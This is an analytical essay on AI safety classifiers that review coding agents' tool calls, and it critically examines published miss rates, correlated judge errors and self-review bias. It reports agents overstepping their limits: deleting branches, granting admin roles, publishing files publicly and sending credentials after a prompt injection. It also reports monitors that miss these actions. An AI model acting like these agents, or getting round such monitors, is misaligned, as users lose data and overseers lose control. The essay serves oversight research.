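Hard questions could also make models fail together without any shared flaw. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average error correlation was 0.39, and all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Question difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall against independent judges, or about 14% when the questions were divided more finely by difficulty.

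Shared errors also affect how one model grades another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure of similarity that they call CAPA. It starts from the probability that two models give the same answer, based on the probabilities each assigns to the options. It then subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy, and divides by the most that agreement could exceed this expectation:

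CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The correction is needed because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on at least 81% of questions. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and higher values mean they make more similar mistakes.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation could arise because accurate models deserve higher scores and may also resemble a good judge. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for all nine judges. For example, a large Qwen model scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a larger Llama model at 67%, although the Llama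 model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

Kim and colleagues attribute such generous grading to the judge marking a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. This can also inflate a developer's test scores when a related model grades the tests. By analogy, a classifier might approve the agent's mistake if both misread the user's request in the same way.

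That analogy is an inference. These studies of language models used questions with known answers or asked models to judge written answers, and none measured whether a safety classifier misses dangerous tool calls made by the agent it checks.

### Models that judge their own actions

A model might also judge an action more leniently after taking it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Attribution Bias* on ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic.

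In the main experiments, a model wrote a change to some code and then rated it, either in the same response or in its next turn, after a follow-up request. For comparison, the model also rated the same code in a fresh conversation, where the code was part of the user's message.

Khullar and colleagues checked the correctness ratings against the software's own tests. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working change gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, but dropped to 0.92 in the follow-up format and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in one response. The ratings rose mostly for faulty code.

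The effect also appeared in safety decisions. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve code influenced by a prompt injection. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action. Letting one of the models reason at greater length did not consistently help.

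Telling a model who wrote the code made little difference. In a fresh conversation, ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt attributed the code to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. The leniency came from the layout of the conversation and was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. With code from another model, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the formats that caused trouble with the model's own code. A developer who tests a self-review on fixed examples that the model didn't write could therefore overestimate how well it works.

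Khullar and colleagues found that moving the action to a new context largely avoids the bias. This supports the separate review requests that auto mode and Auto-review have used, and it counts against follow-up questions that reuse the agent's conversation to save money. Cursor's reviewer and Anthropic's server-side review run within the agent's stream of requests, so their exposure to the bias depends on whether the reviewing model receives the action as material to judge or as its own earlier turn.

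The figure of 0.99 also counts against the most pessimistic reading of the studies on correlated errors. In a fresh conversation, a model could recognise its own faulty code almost perfectly, so a classifier and an agent with the same weights won't necessarily make the same mistakes. Checking code may simply be easier than writing it. But Khullar and colleagues tested short, simple tasks, not long agent sessions. Whether code passes its tests is also a clearer question than whether a user agreed to a deletion.

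### Ways to lower the correlation

The classifier might not share the agent's mistakes, because its task is narrower and it may notice a danger that the agent overlooked while pursuing its goal. Khullar and colleagues' fresh-conversation result gives some support for this in the case of faulty code, but it doesn't measure r or cover consent.

Another possible remedy is to give the classifier different inputs from the agent's, such as the stripped transcript in auto mode. A developer could also add a fixed rule engine, an ordinary program that checks facts against written rules and can't be persuaded by text. Zanolini (2026) found in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* that AI monitors for payment approval can fail together when they read the same record, and that separate records and a rule engine both helped.

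The measurements supporting those two remedies therefore come from payments. A payment can be compared with an invoice or a supplier's details, whereas no database records whether a user who said "old branches" meant the remote ones. A rule engine could still block every remote deletion until the user confirms it, but only if whoever wrote the rules had thought of remote deletions. That person might share the assumption that misled the agent.

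Among the most capable models, using one from another company has little effect on how correlated their errors are. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between such models from different companies, and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. Pairing a highly capable model with a small one that anyone can download lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the small models chose the right answer only 66% of the time, compared with 89% for the capable ones.

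When two layers have different miss rates, p and q, the rate at which both miss is pq + r·√(p(1−p)q(1−q)), where r is the correlation between their misses. Hossain and colleagues' averages give rough estimates. Two capable judges, each wrong on 11% of pairs with a correlation of 0.44, would both be wrong on about 5.5% of them. A capable judge and a small one would both be wrong on about 4.8%, but on about 29% of pairs the small model would contradict a capable judge that was right. A model like that could constantly interrupt users if it were used as a safety classifier.

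Some problems with panels of models matter less for a classifier, because a classifier can block an action alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Models that share a mistake can outvote the one that is right. If any check can block the action, one correct check is enough, although each extra check adds its own false positives.

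A developer could measure the overlap by collecting dangerous actions that its agent actually proposed and running the classifier on them. The miss rate would then include the correlation. In the example with p = 10% and r = 0.5, it would be 55%, while a test on dangerous actions in general would give 10%. Anthropic's set of overeager actions is closer to such a test than its invented attempts at data theft, though the set is small. The result would apply only to that pair of models, so the developer would need to repeat the test after replacing either the agent or the classifier.

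## Who trains the classifier, writes its rules and decides when it runs?

A developer can make a safety classifier by writing instructions for a general-purpose model, training a model on labelled examples, or training a probe that reads the agent's internal activations. The choice affects who else could make the classifier, because an outsider can write instructions but usually can't access the activations.

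### Instructions to a general model

As Anthropic described auto mode in March 2026, its classifier was Sonnet 4.6, a general model working from written instructions. Anthropic calls the classifier "tuned" to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes but describes no special training, only adjustments to the wording of the instructions, such as telling it to err on the side of blocking. OpenAI's Auto-review also ran on a general model in April.

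The easiest kind of classifier to set up is a general model prompted to classify text. In *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI models, gives the example of a prompt that asks for a yes or no on whether a text contains harmful content. Simple prompts like this can be highly accurate. The classifier also improves when general models do. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risks and what the user wanted.

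The main drawback is the computing cost, since every check runs a whole language model. Anthropic also found that its classifier often recognised a dangerous action but was too quick to conclude that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions to correct this, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### Training on examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological and other weapons. These classifiers check conversations, not tool calls, but a developer could train a classifier for tool calls in a similar way. Sharma and colleagues first tried prompting models to act as classifiers. They preferred fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights through further training, because it let them correct weaknesses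 systematically and reduced the compute needed to run the classifier.

Sharma and colleagues start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model then writes requests that cover these categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. Most models would refuse to write the harmful ones, so the team uses a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic has trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. Another model filters out any remaining refusals. To vary the examples, the team translates and paraphrases them and adds known tricks for getting past safeguards. It also adds harmless text collected from contractors.

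They use this data to fine-tune one model to check the user's input and another to check Claude's answer. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second model estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer there.

An outside company could write a constitution and fine-tune a model, but it would have more trouble getting a capable helpful-only model, which a developer has good reason not to share. The rules and the labels both come from the constitution, so test cases generated from it wouldn't reveal its mistakes.

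Using generated examples to train a classifier would be harder for user consent than for chemistry. The developer would have to generate thousands of vague requests like "clean up old branches", decide what each imaginary user had agreed to, and hope that real users mean the same thing. Anthropic's 52 real cases of overeager actions would be a small sample for checking whether they do.

### Reading the agent's activations

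Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's successor to this system. They replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the conversation, since an answer can look harmless until one sees the question. They also added a linear probe. At each token, the probe computes

score = w · a + b

where a is the list of activations from all the model's layers, w is a list of learned weights, one for each activation, and b is a learned constant. A positive score means that the probe considers the exchange more likely harmful than harmless.

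Training the probe is harder because each label applies to a complete exchange, but the probe has to score an unfinished one. If two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead give most weight to the tokens where the probe assigns the highest probability of harm, so it can rate the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also average the score over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word doesn't cause the whole exchange to be classified as harmful.

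A probe needs almost no extra computation because it uses activations the agent has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's Gemma models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

In the final system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 screens all exchanges and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final score for those exchanges weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% more computation, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

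Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, from the 0.38% published in 2025 to 0.05%. When Cunningham and colleagues compared several designs on production traffic, the older design refused 0.073% and a two-stage version without a probe refused 0.036%. With the probe, the system needed much less compute and was harder to defeat in their tests, but it didn't have the lowest refusal rate.

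The probe's results also bear on whether a detector needs to be separate from the model it monitors. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a fine-tuned classifier's scores than two fine-tuned classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone. They chose the combination weights on the same test set they used to report results, which somewhat inflates those results, though equal weights did nearly as well. These results compare detectors with each other, so they don't show how often the probe catches mistakes that the guarded model itself would make.

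According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, Google DeepMind independently published a design very similar to Anthropic's in the same month, January 2026.

A company that accesses an agent only through its public interface can't build such a probe because it never receives the activations. The Frontier Model Forum notes that even the developer generally has to retrain a probe for each new model version.

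### Who writes the rules

In March, Anthropic gave auto mode's classifier a template with three slots for the customer. The fixed part covered how to work out what a command does, how to read the user's consent, and in what order to apply the rules. The slots held the customer's trusted systems, the actions to block and the exceptions. Anthropic filled them with defaults, including more than twenty block rules.

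Anthropic has since divided the block rules into two lists, making four lists in all. A listed exception or a specific request from the user overrides a "soft" denial but not a "hard" one. Customers write their entries in ordinary prose, and a command prints the built-in lists. Entries from an organisation and its individual programmers all apply, so a programmer's exception can override the organisation's soft denial. An organisation that wants a firm boundary has to use a hard denial or a permission rule that applies before the classifier runs.

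Customers can replace even the built-in "hard" denials. Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that customers who write their own list of hard denials without the marker that keeps the defaults discard the built-in rule against sending data outside. They also stop receiving Anthropic's updates to the default list.

Claude Code can also draft the list of trusted systems. It looks at the project's files and at the servers and storage locations named in commands that Claude ran in recent sessions, so the draft could include a server that Claude contacted by mistake. The draft is worth reading closely, because the user has to accept or discard it as a whole and can edit individual entries only afterwards.

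OpenAI publishes Auto-review's policy as two files in Codex's public code repository. Enterprises can replace the organisation-specific section, and individual users can set their own policy, but the enterprise's version takes precedence. Anyone can read the files without installing Codex, and a public repository normally also keeps a history of changes. Anthropic's documented commands print the four lists, but not the fixed instructions that surround them.

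If the rules are published, an outsider can check whether they address remote deletions and whether any exception is so broad that it cancels the rule. An outsider could also give the same rules to a different model and look for cases where its verdicts differ from the classifier's.

Reading the rules doesn't show how well the classifier follows them. Anthropic's March instructions already established that "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a batch deletion, but the classifier still treated vague requests as consent. The files also don't show which model applies the rules, or prove that the classifier on the developer's server received the same text.

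### Who runs the classifier

Whoever runs the classifier can change its behaviour without editing the published rules. According to their makers' descriptions, neither auto mode nor Auto-review leaves the decision to an unconnected company, so the last column of this table shows what a contract might provide.

| | Developer runs it (auto mode) | Customer runs it (open weights) | Third company runs it |
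|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the threshold | Anthropic; customers can change the rules | Customer | Host, within the contract |
| Updates the model | Anthropic; customers can choose a model for requests sent by Claude Code | Customer, by installing new weights | Host |
| Switches it off | Anthropic, the customer's administrators, or the user by changing mode | Customer | Host, or whoever sends it the tool calls |
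| Reads the logs | Anthropic can log what reaches its servers; customers have denials and local transcripts | Customer | Host, and anyone the contract names |

Anthropic's power to switch auto mode off from its servers is less alarming than it looks, because new sessions then start in manual mode, where the user approves actions.

Anthropic's servers have done more of the reviewing since a change of default, which *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a reference page on a personal website, dates to 19 September 2026. Customers can opt out and have Claude Code send its own classifier requests. Anthropic now lets them choose the model for those requests and explains how to confirm the choice in a debug log. Customers could use this setting to avoid having the same model as both agent and classifier, but it doesn't control the server's review.

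When Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers, they set each one's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a dataset of chatbot conversations. This made the comparison fair, but it meant they fixed the amount of interruption first and accepted whatever miss rate resulted. A host whose main concern was safety could instead start with the highest miss rate it would tolerate and accept the resulting interruptions. Anthropic publishes no numerical threshold for auto mode, whose strictness depends partly on how its instructions are worded.

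Access to logs matters because the two kinds of error appear in different records. Anthropic gives customers a list of recently denied actions, usually with the name of the rule involved, which helps them find harmless actions that the classifier blocked. The list doesn't include actions that the classifier wrongly allowed, so customers would have to look for those in the session transcripts. Codex also keeps Auto-review's transcripts on the user's computer by default, and OpenAI suggests analysing them before changing the policy.

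### Should the developer be the host?

The developer has some advantages over an outside host. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents, including one in which an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another in which an agent tried to alter the structure of a live database. An outside host would have to wait for its own incidents or persuade the developer to share its log. The developer can also use the agent's activations and run the check alongside the agent without sending anything to another company.

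But the developer also bears the commercial cost of each wrongly blocked action. The user sees the interruption immediately and may switch to a competitor, whereas a harmful action that the classifier misses can go unnoticed for months. Cunningham and colleagues write that the 2025 system's refusals and computing costs made it less practical to deploy, even though it wrongly refused fewer than one request in 200. In August, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on its individual and Team plans for the classifier's extra tokens. Those customers now have one less reason to avoid the classifier, but Anthropic has a reason to keep it cheap because it covers the expense itself.

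A developer has something to lose when its classifier misses a harmful action, since a deleted production database is terrible publicity. But outsiders can't see the developer's decisions, so they have little basis even for guessing how these incentives balance in any one company.

 

Customers can avoid the developer's conflict of interest by running a classifier themselves. Several companies publish the weights of models made for this purpose. The Frontier Model Forum lists Google's ShieldGemma, with versions from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion and accepts a customised list of harms. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes the customer's written policy as input along with the text to be classified.

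A customer that downloads such a model can set the threshold, keep the logs private and stay on one version for as long as it likes. An outside test of that version then remains valid, which solves the earlier problem of tests done on a classifier no longer in use. However, the customer has to install improvements itself and still relies on Google, Meta or OpenAI for the training.

These models may not suit the job, either. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard detect categories of harmful content, and a command to delete branches contains no such content. Meta's AlignmentCheck is a closer fit because it checks for signs that a prompt injection has turned an agent away from the user's request. But it relies on the agent's reasoning, which the agent's developer may withhold. Small open models also did much worse than the leading models in Hossain and colleagues' comparison of judges, so a customer would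 first need to test one on its own tool calls.

Customers also have a conflict of interest, because they want the work finished. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had rules that let the agent run almost any program through an interpreter such as Python, and another 5% allowed every shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Those users were avoiding constant prompts, so they might leave a classifier alone if it interrupted them less, but some might still loosen one that interfered with their work.

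An independent host would lose less than the developer when the classifier blocks a harmless action, as long as its income didn't depend on the developer's approval. If the developer hired the host and could replace it, the host would face much of the same pressure as the developer. A host paid by customers would also face complaints about interruptions.

The host would also need to receive the user's messages and the agent's commands, which can contain passwords and confidential code. Sending less would protect privacy but give the host less context. The developer could run a probe and send only its score, but then the host would have to trust that score. Each reviewed action would also have to wait for a reply from another company's server.

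Some customers already connect Claude Code to its model through a gateway, a server that relays the traffic. Anthropic warns that a gateway can drop the request for a server-side review or cut off the results, and Claude Code then uses the fallback rules described earlier. An outside classifier would need similar rules for failures, and somebody would have to decide whether work stops when its host is down.

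Anthropic trains the default classifier model and writes the default rules for Claude Code's auto mode, even when customers use it through another company's cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock. These platforms therefore don't provide this kind of independence.

A more modest option is to keep the developer's classifier and add a second one. Claude Code can run a customer's own script, called a hook, before a tool call, and the hook can require the user's approval even in auto mode. The script could pass the command to an open-weight classifier and ask the user for approval whenever that classifier flagged it. This wouldn't need Anthropic's cooperation or a new company, and the second classifier could only add caution. But if it added too many approval requests, users would go back to clicking "approve".

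## What do the developers' own scores show?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested their own classifiers and published some of the results. Anthropic released its first scores with its March 2026 description of auto mode, when the classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic ran auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' Claude Code sessions to find out how often it blocks harmless work. Anthropic doesn't say who checked that these calls were harmless. It measured misses using 52 real overeager actions that employees had refused at the time or that came to light afterwards. This set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and somebody has to record and label it. Anthropic also generated 1,000 attempts to leak data, for example by posting it to a website, pushing code to an untrusted server or putting a password in a web address. Many were disguised.

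| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 generated cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

### What the second stage costs

The fast stage alone would block about 850 of the 10,000 harmless calls. The second stage clears about 810 of those, leaving 40 blocked. It also releases some calls that the fast stage correctly flagged, namely about 10% of the overeager actions and 4% of the data leaks.

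Auto mode would be hard to use without the second stage. A session returns to manual approval after 20 denials. At a false-positive rate of 8.5%, an entirely harmless session would reach that limit after about 235 reviewed calls on average, compared with 5,000 calls at 0.4%. Anthropic says that a false positive usually leads to only one retry, because the agent finds another way to proceed.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous calls are, which Anthropic doesn't publish. If one reviewed call in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 calls the second stage prevents about 810 mistaken blocks and lets through about one extra dangerous action. If one in 100 is dangerous, it prevents roughly as many mistaken blocks but lets through about ten extra dangerous actions. It also matters how harmful those actions are, since 800 fewer interruptions might justify ten overwritten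 scratch files but wouldn't justify ten deleted databases.

### How much 52 cases can show

A miss rate of 17% on 52 cases presumably means that the classifier missed nine. With so few cases, chance has a large effect on the result. A common way to express this is the Wilson interval, which gives the range of true miss rates that fit the observed one reasonably well. For an observed rate p in n cases, its limits are

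(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With nine misses in 52 cases, the interval runs from about 9% to 30%. A classifier that misses one overeager action in ten could have produced Anthropic's result, and so could one that misses nearly three in ten.

The fast stage's 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of misses in 52, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic doesn't explain the figure, but it may have averaged several runs, since a model can give different verdicts on the same input. The 17% could be an average too.

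The classifier missed 57 of the 1,000 generated leaks, which gives a much narrower interval, from 4.4% to 7.3%. But this interval covers only the kind of leak that Anthropic generated, so it can't show how often the classifier would miss the leaks that agents attempt in practice.

The interval for the 52 cases also leaves out errors that aren't due to chance. Anthropic tuned the fast stage on these cases to catch more of them than the second stage. They are therefore not a held-out test set, which contains only cases the developer hasn't seen and so can't have used for tuning. The 6.6% is probably too favourable because of this.

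The set also contains only actions that somebody noticed. If an employee approved a dangerous command and nobody spotted it later, it isn't among the 52. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit in its tests of the code reviewer mentioned earlier, which include only faults that people had already identified.

The labels also involve judgement. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the question was whether the user had consented. For example, somebody had to decide that a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) didn't cover a force-push. If another labeller thought the user had consented in three of the nine misses, the miss rate would be 6 in 49, or 12%. If that labeller instead found three more unauthorised actions among the calls that the classifier had allowed, the rate would be 12 in 55, or 22%.

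These qualifications are easily lost when people repeat the number. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, says the classifier catches "roughly 83% of overeager behaviors" without mentioning the 52 cases. The abstract of *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an academic test that found a higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks, describes Anthropic's 17% miss rate as a rate "on production traffic", but that figure comes from selected cases. Anthropic has published no miss rate for ordinary traffic.

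In March, Anthropic called the 17% "the honest number". It said auto mode was a substantial improvement for users who had turned off permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action. How auto mode compares with a typical user's own review depends on how carefully that user reads the prompts.

### The classifier against 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic published a comparison with human reviewers in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

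The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. Anthropic adds that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The remaining cells of the table follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
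| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A difference of 800 to six is too large to be due to chance. Requiring approval from both auto mode and the tester would have stopped only six more commands, raising the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These counts also give a value for the error correlation r, though between the classifier and a person rather than between the classifier and the agent:

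r = (137 × 110 − 800 × 6) / √(143 × 910 × 937 × 116) ≈ 0.09

The testers' mistakes therefore overlapped with the classifier's only slightly more than expected by chance. The testers were still a poor second check because they approved almost everything.

Even this small overlap matters for the March test, whose cases came partly from actions employees had refused. In the August study, auto mode missed 4% of the commands testers refused (6 of 143), but 12% of those they approved (110 of 910). If Anthropic had tested only on the refused commands, it would have measured a miss rate of 4% instead of 11%. One explanation is that some dangers are harder for both people and the classifier to spot. The March set also included actions discovered later, so the effect there may have been smaller, but it would probably still make the classifier's performance look better than it was.

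The study reasonably simulates a user who has been clicking "approve" for hours. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Data from real use are consistent with this. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, although Anthropic accepts that most of these are probably for safe commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem to read some requests.

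The study is less representative of programmers protecting their own work, because the testers had no project to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But knowing they were being evaluated could also have made them more careful. Anthropic reports no comparison with people who were told to look for dangerous commands, so the study provides little evidence about the careful reviewers Anthropic had in mind in March.

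The test may also have been easier for the classifier than its usual work. The dangerous command came from the study's designers, not from an agent that had interpreted a vague request too broadly. If the command was clearly dangerous and unrelated to the user's task, the classifier didn't have to judge how far the user's consent went. Misjudging that caused most of the misses examined in March. Auto mode's 11% miss rate in August therefore doesn't show that it had improved on the earlier 17%.

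Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the study used. If the vendor showed each of 20 commands to about 50 testers, the study would still provide a lot of evidence about the testers, but it would have tested the classifier on only 20 different commands.

The August results also lack a false-positive rate. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The only published false-positive rate is still the 0.4% from March, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier's default model, rules and inputs. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions since mid-May at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, included a denial. It presents this as evidence that auto mode does "real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But the 10% includes both correct and mistaken denials, so it doesn't measure how often auto mode blocked harmless calls.

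### Sessions that Anthropic's pipeline flagged

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026, starting with those that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, and only from accounts that had agreed to share their data with it. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. For severity, 0 meant a reversible change to the user's own workspace, 7 meant damage such as deleted rows in a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

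Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Anthropic found a lower rate in auto mode at every severity level it tested.

This evidence has an advantage over the paid study because the users were doing their own work and the agent proposed the actions itself. However, the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't publish how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode. For example, if the pipeline flagged 1,000 of 10,000 manual sessions and 2,625 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, the published rates of 6.3% and 2.4% would each give 63 harmful sessions. The two modes would then be equally dangerous, even though the published percentages differ by a factor of 2.6.

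There is no evidence that the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions that much more often. The bias could also go the other way if auto mode sessions ran longer, since each would have had more opportunities for harm and the lower percentage would be more impressive. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. A fair comparison would need the flagging rates and would have to account for differences in session length and type of work.

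The grading could also favour auto mode if the grading model makes the same mistakes about consent as the classifier. The harmful actions that remain in auto mode include those the classifier wrongly classed as having the user's consent. A grading model with the same fault would record those actions as requested and leave them out of the 2.4%. Manual sessions haven't passed through the classifier, so the same fault would probably hide a smaller share of their harm. Anthropic doesn't name the grading model or report how often people agreed with its grades.

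In an article about the August announcement, *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions*, the trade publication Help Net Security credits "internal and independent testing" with finding auto mode safer than manual approval. But Anthropic ran the session analysis itself and hired the vendor that collected the testers' responses. The announcement also describes tests by two outside firms, Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs, but gives no comparison with manual approval from either.

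### OpenAI's denominators, categories and labels

OpenAI's scores for Auto-review date from April 2026, when the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking. To measure interruptions, Trębacz and colleagues sampled requests from March that OpenAI's own users had approved. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them. They also report an effective approval rate of 99.93% across all actions, including those that stayed inside the sandbox and never reached the reviewer. The reviewer therefore denied 0.9% of the sampled requests, or 0.07% of all actions.

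Neither figure is quite a false-positive rate. Trębacz and colleagues list careless approval by users among their reasons for building Auto-review, so some of the denied requests may have been dangerous ones that a user should have refused. The 0.9% also isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, because OpenAI's sandbox lets most harmless actions run without review, which leaves the reviewer with a different and possibly harder mixture of actions.

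OpenAI used partly or wholly synthetic cases for its safety tests because its internal traffic contained too few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, which include unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. On the hard version of the MonitoringBench benchmark, the reviewer's recall was 96.1%. This test counts a run as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it, so a run could count because the reviewer rejected a harmless step, even if it would have allowed the harmful one. OpenAI doesn't say how many cases any of these tests used, so a reader can't calculate an interval like the one for Anthropic's 52.

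The highest safety score, a recall of 99.3% on prompt injection, covers three categories of attack: running an attacker's code from outside, stealing secrets and uploading data to an external destination. According to a footnote, recall falls to 90.2% when all categories count, including destructive deletions and data tampering. The same reviewer's miss rate is then 9.8% instead of 0.7%, or 14 times as high.

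OpenAI doesn't publish the size of the categories left out of the main figure, so the reviewer's catch rate on them can only be estimated. Assuming the 90.2% pools every case, the reviewer caught about 81% of the attacks in those categories if they made up half the cases, and about 63% if they made up a quarter. That rate would be more useful than either published figure to a customer who mainly fears deleted files.

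Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer allowed most of the missed attacks because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. This is fair, since a reviewer shouldn't block trivial actions just because they are labeled dangerous in a test set. But it means some of the labels may be wrong, and correcting them changes the score.

Suppose there are 1,000 attacks and the reviewer misses 98, which gives a recall of 90.2%. Researchers look through the misses and decide that 70 weren't worth blocking. With those removed, the reviewer has caught 902 of 930 attacks, and recall rises to 97%. If the researchers examine only the misses, removing cases can only raise recall.

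They would also need to check the 902 attacks that the reviewer blocked. If 200 of those were equally trivial, recall would be 702 of 730, or about 96%, and the reviewer would have 200 false positives that the first calculation left out. The labellers should therefore review all the cases without knowing the reviewer's verdicts. OpenAI left its 90.2% uncorrected, which is better than quietly dropping the cases that researchers excused, but the main figure still excludes whole categories.

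OpenAI's reviewer may no longer be the one it tested. OpenAI's *Белешке о издању* (2026), the Serbian edition of its release notes, announced that GPT-5.4 would stop being available in Codex on 31 August for users signed in with ChatGPT. The notice doesn't mention Auto-review, and OpenAI hasn't made clear which model Auto-review now uses. OpenAI's documentation for the feature still refers readers to the April post for evaluation results.

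### What only the developer knows

Developers can test on incidents that an outsider might never think of. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped both. Neither case involved an attacker, so a tester inventing attacks would normally miss them. But Anthropic chose them as examples of success, so they don't help estimate how often auto mode fails.

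Both companies have also voluntarily published results that they had commercial reasons to leave out, such as Anthropic's 17% and OpenAI's footnote. Anthropic also describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. This happened before auto mode launched, so it isn't a score for the classifier. But Anthropic concedes that a classifier has nothing unusual to catch when the instruction comes from the user. The later rule against sending data outside, which applies even if the user gives permission, should help in such cases, but Anthropic has published no score for it.

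Outsiders don't know how many versions or test runs came before the published ones. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a classifier on the same 52 cases, and each has a true miss rate of 20%. If their errors are independent, the best-scoring version will miss about six cases on average, or 12%, purely by luck. The effect would be smaller if the versions were similar, but the developer could still publish the lowest figure without misreporting anything. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, and a developer choosing a figure for publicity would be unlikely to choose 17%. However, Anthropic published no scores for the versions of the classifier's input that it rejected.

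The developer also decides when to publish. At a conference in July 2026, Cat Wu of Anthropic said that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack" and would publish some evaluations "in the coming weeks", according to the programmer Simon Willison. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that, from the following week, auto mode would be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It added the news to the top of the August post and noted that the data below applied only to Claude Code.

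## How independent have the outside tests been?

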